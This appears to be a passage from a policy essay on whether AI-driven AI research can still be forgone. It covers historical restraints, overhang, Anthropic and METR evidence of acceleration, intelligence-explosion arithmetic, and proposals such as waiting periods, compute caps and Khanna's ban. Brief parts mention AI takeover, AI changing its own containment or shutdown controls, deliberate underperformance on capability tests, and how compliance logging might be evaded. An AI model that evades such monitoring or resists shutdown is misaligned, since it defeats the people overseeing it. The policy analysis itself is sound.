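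| Technology | Estimated value resisted |
|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives |

Eleven more candidates, from airships to recreational drugs, have not yet been investigated. The list includes only cases where restraint happened, or is thought to have happened, so it can't show how often restraint succeeds. It also groups Germany's closure of working reactors with geoengineering, which nobody uses on any scale.

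The three studies show that societies sometimes turn down large benefits. But AI Impacts acknowledges that the benefits were often spread so widely that no company or government could have captured most of them. It gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A technology worth a trillion dollars to the world may have offered any one company only a small fraction of that.

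### When people refuse speed

Three of the refusals in the table were decisions not to go faster. The supersonic airliner would have shortened flights, gene splicing was about to speed up biology, and challenge trials would have tested vaccines sooner. In each case people could still use the old method. These three are the closest to forgoing acceleration, so they deserve more weight than the bans on weapons.

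Challenge trials may be the closest case. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give some volunteers a vaccine and others a placebo, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease in daily life. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the disease, so they need fewer people and less time. According to AI Impacts, researchers had already run at least 60 such trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 pathogens.

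The case for speed was unusually strong during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Medical Challenge Trials* reports that Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators did not authorise it until December, when about 320,000 Americans had died of the disease. The trials accounted for most of the delay. The paper cites an estimate that an earlier rollout would have saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

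Proposals for challenge trials appeared in March 2020, but British researchers did not infect the first volunteers until about a year after the pandemic began. By then regulators had already approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. No legislature had to ban the faster method, because drug companies and researchers already needed approval from ethics boards, a requirement in American law since 1974. Anyone who proceeded without approval would have risked their standing in medicine.

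The companies had less at stake than the public, however. AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing two months earlier, since demand for vaccines wasn't changing that quickly. The philosopher Nicholas Evans also questioned the promised benefit, arguing that a successful trial might not lead to quick development and distribution in the politics of the time. If he was right, the world gave up less than the estimates imply.

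The three attempts to slow something already under way did worse than the three refusals to speed something up, all of which went ahead. The speed limit and the Swedish tax took effect but later ended, and American exchanges never adopted batch auctions. With only six cases, this difference is suggestive at best, but it is the table's strongest support for the idea that forgoing acceleration is easier.

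The refusals also had advantages that another accelerant might lack. The Senate could stop the airliner by withholding money, and ethics boards could block challenge trials by withholding approval. The biologists expected to resume within months and were few enough to persuade one another. Vermeer concluded that a moratorium is unlikely to succeed unless the people involved agree about the risk. He had compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, partly because influential people already propose the rules for these technologies as models for AI. He considered factors including each technology's security risks, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether there were physical assets that a government could control.

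The contrast between gene splicing and editing embryos fits Vermeer's view. Scientists in 1974 argued about a narrow question of laboratory safety, while the debate about embryos involves ethics, more money and far more people, and calls for a worldwide moratorium have divided scientists. But with only four technologies, Vermeer can't separate the effects of agreement and timing. The biologists in 1974 may have agreed readily because few of them had much to lose yet.

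### What happens when a restraint ends?

*Overhang* is unused potential that builds up during a restraint and may be released quickly when the restraint ends. If restraints usually ended in a sudden leap, an early refusal might only postpone the change and make it more abrupt. This worry is common in AI, where chips could keep improving during a ban on training better models. If chips improved by a hypothetical 40% each year, a laboratory that resumed training after five years would have chips more than five times as good.

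AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for this pattern elsewhere. It covered several hundred graphs from 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which track a product's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies from an earlier project on sudden technological progress. To count as a match, a graph had to show a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then unusually fast progress back to the trend because of better inputs.

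The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939. The Second World War diverted industry from racing while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Progress didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose very rapidly for two years but didn't quite return to the old trend, and another pause followed.

Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also went from slow to fast, but no outside restraint had caused the slow periods. Engineers had exhausted one design and needed another. Prohibition was an outside restraint, banning alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, but AI Impacts couldn't find good figures on production costs. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

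A reader commenting on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of overhang that the essay had missed. The treaty limited warships until the 1930s, and the United States built ships at an extraordinary rate during the Second World War. The essay's author looked into it and found something like overhang in the tonnage of the American navy, and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in those of the other great powers. The figures were unreliable, and some appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. The war also explains the building boom at least as well as the end of the treaty does.

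AI Impacts concluded that progress usually resumes at a similar or slower rate after a pause, and offered three tentative explanations. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the coalition that won it still exists while the industry has grown weaker. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that a government has restricted, and some don't return. The industry's inputs may also improve more slowly, because the restricted industry was one of the main customers paying for their improvement. Nuclear power fits this account. Construction costs were falling in the 1960s, and if that trend had continued, reactors would now be a million times cheaper than they are, whereas even enthusiasts expect looser rules to cut costs only tenfold.

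Very few of the several hundred graphs contain a deliberate pause that later ended, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The evidence also concerns restraints that stopped a technology's progress altogether, whereas ordinary progress continues when people forgo acceleration, so investors and skilled workers have less reason to leave. The technology that would allow faster progress may also keep improving if it has other uses, as the jet engine did while racing drivers weren't allowed to buy one.

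## Can AI-driven AI research still be forgone?

Boeing's airliner and Facebook's currency had rich backers but no users, whereas the laboratories that would have to give up AI research automation already use it every day. How much they would lose depends on how much of the research AI does.

### Inside the laboratories

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic, which published these figures in June, called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its newest model, Claude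 Mythos Preview, as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed another of the company's staff surveys and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the original program was, and that real training hasn't sped up nearly as much.

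The ability to judge what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with what the researcher did. It judged the best model's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

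Claude can sometimes run a whole project if people set it up. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

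OpenAI has announced that it reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The word "intern" suggests that someone else still decides what the system works on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, according to Fist and Khan.

### Choosing experiments

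Outsiders have begun to test research judgement too. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The models could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a shared coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

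Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A score that took the expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. The models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Their final scores have not accelerated, doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature, but the human experts' submissions had none either. The strongest models may do better than the test suggests, since Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems.

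A more important limitation is that TasteVal gave the models a problem and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

### Has progress as a whole sped up?

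Faster coding and better experiments might not speed up overall progress. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues warned in March 2026 that the existing data came mainly from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI has automated.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation by METR staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

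The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

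Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public record, including the Epoch AI index that showed no speedup by August, is more ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Another common measure, the length of task that a model can complete, is too noisy to show whether progress is speeding up. Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude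 Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's position changed within months. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" when the pace reaches twice the fastest seen before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets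 METR's findings as showing that it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The evidence for a speedup is therefore fairly good for one company and weaker for the industry. If AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's extra 0.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, but both the 80% and the 0.9 could be well off.

### Three levels of automation

Whether anyone can still forgo AI research automation depends on how much of the work a rule would cover.

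At the lowest level, AI is an assistant that writes code, finds bugs and summarises results while people do the rest. Banning this would mean removing something researchers already use, which would be hard. METR (2026) reported in February that its new study of how much AI speeds up programmers had become unreliable, mainly because more of them refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some programmers off. But the theory of adaptation predicts such refusals, and these programmers had used capable coding agents for only a year or so.

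At the next level, AI does most of the research while people choose the goals and judge the results. Anthropic was partway there in August, when Claude led about a quarter of its research and development work. A rule capping the company at that share would be a freeze, and one that sent the work back to people would be a reversal. For a laboratory that has automated less, the same cap would be a refusal. The rule would therefore be harder on the leader than on laggards, though the leader might otherwise be the most willing to support it. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's figures, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If so, a cap at today's share would be a reversal by summer 2027.

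At the highest level, AI designs and trains its successor without people. No laboratory has done this, so banning it would still count as forgoing it. But the ban would resemble the attempt to forgo MIRVs in 1969 more than the ban on blinding lasers, because laboratories are already working towards this level and each fears its rivals. It may also be hard to tell when a company has reached it, since the company could keep a manager who approves every decision but no longer understands most of them. Anthropic says that its engineers already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

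### When would the loop feed itself?

The highest level matters most if AI that does its own research makes progress faster and faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether better software could cause this without new computer chips.

As in Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI's growing help with research competes with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Let *r* be the number of times software output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each further doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. But software has doubled in the meantime, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers to provide it. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

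2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling of software takes 2.7 times as much effort as the last but has only twice the workforce, so it takes 35% longer. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes only 1.26 times as much effort, so it takes 37% less time. If *r* is exactly 1, the effort required and the workforce both double, so software keeps doubling at a steady rate. The table assumes that AI has just taken over all of the research and that the first doubling takes a month.

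| Doubling of software output | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 8 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 5 days |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 300 days | 150 days | About 73 days |

In the last column, the intervals shrink so fast that the model predicts infinite progress after about 81 days. Real progress can't be infinite, so *r* must fall at some point as software approaches physical limits. In the first column, progress fades, but only after a 32-fold gain in less than a year. Forethought compares this gain very roughly to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined, and the 32-fold gain would start from systems that could already do AI research.

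Nobody knows the value of *r*. For image recognition, past research suggests about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's best guess for AI software in general is 1 to 4, but it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because the past figures come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. Within that lower range, progress could either fade or run away.

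### The limits of fixed hardware

Computing power matters because ideas need testing. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for people to think and write code and five for computers to run experiments. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would cut the project to five days. A more capable AI would save more time only if it needed fewer or smaller experiments.

AI might well need fewer experiments, since TasteVal measures the skill of getting by with fewer. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some ideas may work only at a scale that nobody could afford before. If past progress came from finding the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, research on fixed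 hardware would get harder as those ideas ran out.

Training also causes delay, because a new model can take months to train. Forethought suggests dividing efficiency gains between faster training and larger models. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. Forethought's later article *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if every generation of AI takes a fixed time to build, progress can be extremely fast but can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. The time between generations would have to shrink rapidly towards zero for that to happen.

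Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, the strictest theories of a computing bottleneck are wrong. But a bottleneck could still appear later, which he finds more plausible anyway. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

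### A slope or a step?

The politics would depend on whether acceleration arrives gradually or suddenly. If it arrives gradually, there is no clear point just before automation when a legislature could refuse it, and the status quo includes more automation each month.

Suppose the pace of progress doubles over a year and a law takes nine months to pass. Legislators cap the pace at its level when they introduce the bill. At that point, they are only forgoing acceleration. By the time the law takes effect, the pace has risen by 68%, and laboratories have to cut it by about 40% to comply. The bill's opponents would know this from the start, so they would have a strong reason to delay it.

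Legislators could instead set the cap at the pace they expect nine months later. That would forgo less acceleration but depend on forecasts, which have been poor. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their most aggressive model, less than three months old, put the probability of a 1.7-times AI-driven speedup by November at under 4%.

A sudden jump would be easier to forbid in one respect, because legislators could draw a clear line before it. AI assistance may raise the pace only modestly until AI can do the last of the work that people do now, and *r* may then turn out to be well above 1. Before the jump, no business would depend on the faster pace, so a ban would forgo acceleration rather than impose a slowdown. But legislators would have to act on a prediction, with no victims or accidents to point to, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.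 They would also have to act early, because in the *r* = 3 column, a legislature that began debating at the first doubling would still be debating at the fifth. Fist and Khan point out that laboratories also appear to use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them, so the public might not learn of the jump until after it had begun.

METR's evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic is already accelerating gradually, and a sudden jump could still come when people no longer take part in the research. In that case, it is too late to forgo the acceleration that AI assistance has already produced, but it may still be possible to forgo the larger part.

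### Is there still time?

Many who think a decision is still possible think it has to come very soon. Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI system will be able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has also called for a pause. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), wants to put the brakes on "pretty much immediately".

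These are calls for a reversal, because their proponents have concluded that declining to go faster would no longer be enough. They think the time for that kind of restraint is nearly over, so they are asking for a kind that, judging by the earlier cases, is harder to achieve.

Fist and Khan think the government has more time. They propose that it prepare now, by learning what laboratories automate and developing ways to verify compliance, and restrain automation later only if the danger proves real. They cite a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, which would leave several years to decide. Lifland and colleagues' forecast would leave about one year, and METR's November findings make the longer estimate look less safe to rely on.

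If forgoing acceleration means keeping to the pace people set before AI helped much, Cotra's reading implies that it is already too late, at least at Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Axios, rejects a pause for a different reason: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". His argument would apply equally to a rule against automating research.

Others doubt that a large acceleration will come. Progress may flatten as easy gains run out, or chip factories and power grids may fail to keep up. Anthropic describes such a stall as one of three possible futures but thinks it unlikely, because none of its measures has begun to level off yet. Fist and Khan add that AI may keep improving at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without improving as much at messier work. METR's estimate can't settle this, since most of its evidence concerns tasks with checkable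 answers.

The doubters might accept a ban on AI that builds its own successor, because if they are right, it would forgo very little. Fist and Khan hope for this kind of agreement when they propose specific thresholds that people with different forecasts could agree on. A laboratory that expects never to reach a threshold loses nothing by promising to stop there. But the doubters would have good reason to oppose a rule that also covered the AI assistants their engineers use now, because it would restrict useful tools whether or not the acceleration ever came.

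## What would a limit on self-acceleration require?

A law against AI that builds its own successor must still let engineers use the AI assistants they already have, so it needs a dividing line that inspectors can identify. Leicht sorts pacing proposals into three types. *Input limits* reduce the resources, such as computing power, that go into improving AI. *Safety gates* hold a model back until it meets some standard. *Speed limits* cap progress over a given period or restrict how soon a new model may help build the next.

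### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement in November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

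The speed limit is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. As worded in the passage Lifland reprints, the rule would still let the company sell the new model, use it for safety work, and continue capabilities research with older models.

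Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter. Amodei said the wait might get longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). But Häggström complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

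Amodei would also add a safety gate. Once models reached certain capability levels, the government could block their training or use unless safety and security had improved to match. This would be a freeze, since companies would keep the models they had but could not move on to better ones. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. A waiting period needs less judgement, because officials would have to decide whether a model was significantly better than earlier ones and then apply a fixed delay.

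### A ban until safeguards exist

*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Human Control Over AI Act, proposed by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. The act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal guardrails existed and an agency approved the activity. A new agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it.

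Stan's account is based on a summary of the bill and leaves unclear how much of the loop must run without people before the ban applies. The ban could therefore mean either forgoing acceleration that hasn't begun or ending acceleration already under way.

Requiring approval would make the ban easy to maintain, because it would stay in force if the agency did nothing. The Food and Drug Administration keeps edited embryos out of American clinics in this way, by not considering applications. Getting Congress to pass the law would be harder.

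States could act sooner. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Amodei wants states to remain free to act, and argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

### Other work for the same machines

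The plan from the Institute for Progress would restrict nothing yet. If the danger proves real, Fist and Khan want the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and give companies incentives to move their resources to other work. That work would include applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as well as making AI safer and using it for defence, for example to patch flaws in widely used software. If the thresholds lie beyond anything laboratories now do, the plan would forgo acceleration rather than impose a slowdown.

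One of the plan's seven preparatory goals is to extend the American lead in AI to give the country more time to manage the risks. A reader objected that this could mean speeding up the research that the plan might later restrict.

Ajeya Cotra has made a similar proposal to shift much of the work that AI systems do from building stronger AI to protecting people from the risks. She told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI in their safety work as it improves. The difficulty, she said, is knowing when to trust the results, because checking everything will slow the work down and not checking may give the AI enough power to take over. Shifting this work would be a slowdown for a company whose AI already does capabilities research, while a promise about the work of future models would only forgo acceleration.

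Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, apply the same idea to computing power. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. When it limits capabilities research to about a fifth, the share for customers rises to 51%, and the shares for safety research and monitoring misuse also rise. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

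Unlike an order to train fewer models, this keeps a company's chips running and, in the example, gives it 2.7 times as much computing power to sell. That compensates the company without using taxpayers' money, and the earlier cases suggest that a reversal usually needs some form of compensation. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers, apparently without any law requiring it.

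This compensation is only partial. Companies presumably spend so much on research because they expect it to earn more in the long run than extra customers would today. But part of that gain comes from getting ahead of rivals, and a company loses less of it if its rivals face the same limit. A company with few customers waiting would gain the least from the exchange.

A cap on a share of computing power also weakens as the total grows. If a company cuts research from 60% of its computing power to 15% and then quadruples its number of chips, it will have as much computing power for research as it had before the cut. California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker also introduced on 7 December, might account for such growth. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit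 the share that the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to recursive self-improvement, and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

### A deal with China

*Plan A* comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that Lifland, Larsen and Dean belong to. It appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, and co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explains it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, and AI would keep improving at closer to its historic pace. Companies would publish how they train their models. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years.

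Plan A begins by forgoing acceleration. In the mid-2030s it becomes a freeze, when countries stop at AI that can do experts' work more cheaply and quickly than the experts can. The scenario's economy still roughly doubles every year, so people living through it would be unlikely to call it a slowdown.

The plan is also meant to prevent an overhang. Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed after some years, laboratories would resume the race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Each country would therefore have to be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. The countries could give each other kill switches, or build the data centres in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada), where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The plan gives anything like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

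| Proposal | What it restricts | What starts it | Who decides | What stays allowed | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait | Use of a new model in capabilities research | A significantly better model | An agency, under a new law | Sales, safety work, research with older models | Slowdown at first, then forgoing acceleration |
| Amodei's safety gate | Training or use of risky models | Capability ahead of safety | The government | Existing models | Freeze |
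| Khanna's ban | AI that improves itself | The law taking effect | A new federal agency | Whatever the agency approves | Refusal, or removal if it covers assistants |
| Institute for Progress plan | Severely risky automated research | Thresholds set beforehand | The government | Applications, defence, safety research | Refusal, if the thresholds lie ahead |
| Cap on research computing | Share of computing power for improving AI | A start date | Companies, or a state office in California | Serving customers, safety research | Slowdown |
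| Plan A | Rapid progress driven by automated research | An agreement with China | Each government, checked by the others | Progress near its historic pace | Forgoing acceleration, then a freeze |

### What would a 75-day wait do?

The first row of the table needs some arithmetic. Suppose a laboratory takes 120 days to develop each model, needs the previous model's help throughout, and starts as soon as that model is ready. It finishes about three models a year. If it has to wait 75 days before it can start, each cycle lasts 195 days and it finishes 1.9 models a year, or 38% fewer. For a development cycle of *d* days, the number of models a year is

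365 ÷ (*d* + 75).

The shorter the cycle, the more the wait matters:

| Development cycle | Models a year without the wait | Models a year with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 1.0 | 0.8 | 17% |
| 120 days | 3.0 | 1.9 | 38% |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 3.5 | 71% |
| 5 days | 73 | 4.6 | 94% |

Under these assumptions, no laboratory could finish more than about 4.9 models a year (365 ÷ 75), however good its AI became at research. This matches Forethought's finding about model generations that take a fixed time to build.

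Whether the wait is a slowdown depends on when it begins. If it began while the cycle was still 120 days, the laboratory would fall from 3 models a year to 1.9, a drop its staff would notice. If AI had already shortened the cycle to 45 days, the wait would return it to 120, a bigger cut from the current pace. A legislature that wanted only to forgo acceleration could start with a short wait and lengthen it as development got faster, from zero with a 120-day cycle to 60 days with a 60-day cycle. Amodei's agency could lengthen the wait this way, though he would have it begin at 60 days or more.

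The table exaggerates the effect, because laboratories wouldn't stop research during the wait. Suppose the older model is 80% as productive as the new one. In 75 days it does work that would take the new model 60 days, and the new model does the remaining 60 days of work afterwards. The cycle lasts 135 days, and the laboratory completes 2.7 models a year, only 11% fewer than before. The limit of 4.9 a year also disappears, since a laboratory could use the same old model to build two generations in a row.

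This is why *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds a modest effect from waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Häggström's rougher estimate for the 14-day wait is 84 days, assuming six more generations of Claude and no progress during each wait. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. All of these delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

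A nine-month wait would make the older model a much poorer substitute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested such a wait in August, as one of four options for a domestic law. If it had taken effect in December 2026, researchers would have had to go back to models that had finished training by March, so it would have been a slowdown from its first day.

A wait has no effect if the company wouldn't have used the new model sooner. For example, a 75-day wait doesn't delay a company that already tests each model for 75 days before its researchers can use it, but it delays a company that tests for 50 days by 25 days.

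Companies could also avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps. Ten improvements of 4% each compound to 48%, but if officials compared each model only with the one before, none might count as "significantly greater capabilities". To prevent this, officials would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

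### Seeing inside a laboratory

Anyone can see a product launch, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But outsiders can't tell whether the AI helping an engineer finished training last week or last year.

For a waiting rule, the most useful evidence would be a log of which model did which job. A log is easy to keep, but an auditor would still have to decide whether each job helped improve capabilities. If a safety researcher asked the new model to fix a fault in software that the training team also uses, the repair would help both teams. The new model could also help build its successor indirectly, if the company sold access to it during the wait and then trained the next model on its conversations with customers. Larsen and Dean track this kind of use separately, and in their example it takes up 2% of the company's computing power.

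Under Larsen and Dean's broader system, a company logs every job its chips run, classifies each one by purpose and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor verifies. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if its main purpose is safety. This rule stops companies from passing off capabilities work as safety research, but it also gives them a reason to avoid safety research that makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean concede that a crisp definition is hard to write and that there are many edge cases.

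One option from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues avoids the problem of definition. It would require a company to use, for example, at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't need to judge whether it was really about safety. A company is unlikely to disguise its best training methods as safety research if it then has to show them to its competitors.

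A government could instead measure the pace of progress. *AI accelerating AI progress*, an undated set of slides from before GPT-5, proposed that a laboratory without adequate protections should pause if it made three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020 to 2023 pace, in under 18 months. A second trigger was AI that could do a wide range of research tasks on its own. The first trigger detects acceleration only after it has happened, and the same data can support very different estimates, as METR found at Anthropic.

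The slides also suggested surveys and randomised trials to check whether AI had caused the speedup. Cotra said that in METR's first large trial of this kind, programmers using AI were slower than those without it, though she didn't expect that to last. The refusals that spoiled METR's later trial suggest that such trials are getting harder to run.

Under a cap on capability growth, companies might also try to do badly on the official test, or delay taking it, because a high score could restrict them. At present they have a commercial reason to make their models look as capable as possible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues want some tests kept private so that companies can't prepare for them, but a company doesn't need to prepare to get a low score.

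### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Amodei's answer to most of these problems is the *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Banking regulators already place supervisors inside some banks. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and Anthropic adopted the practice without waiting for its competitors.

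One weakness is that the company can decide what the public sees, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence from METR's autumn assessment. Khanna's auditors would report to a government agency, which could presumably read what a company wanted to hide from its competitors. Even an evaluator working inside the company can miss a lot without reliable logs, and Khanna's bill would also make it a crime for employees to disable logging.

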